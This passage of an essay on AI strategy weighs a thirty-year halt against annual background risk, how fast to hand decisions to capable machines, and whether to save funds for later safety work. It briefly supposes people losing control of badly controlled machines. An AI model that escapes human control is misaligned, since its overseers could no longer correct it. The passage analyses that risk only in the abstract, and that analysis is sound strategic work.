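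A thirty-year halt carries a background risk of about 3% if the annual risk is 0.1%, but about 26% if it is 1%. A halt that long therefore makes sense only if the present is fairly safe and research during the halt makes deployment much safer. The case for it is stronger if the period after the transition would be dangerous, because there is then less reason to reach that period soon. Rushing makes sense only in roughly the opposite case, when the present is very dangerous, the later period would be much safer, and more research would do little to reduce the risk of the transition.

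Once capable machines exist, how fast to hand over work and decisions to them depends less on which period is riskiest than on whether taking extra years would bring useful experience with the machines or mainly prolong exposure to badly controlled ones.

Which period is riskiest affects how much money to set aside for later safety work. If the period after the transition is the most dangerous, saving some money to spend a century from now might do more good than spending everything today. But the money would be useless if people had already lost control of the machines, so even then it would be unwise to save it instead of funding cheap and effective work on the transition.
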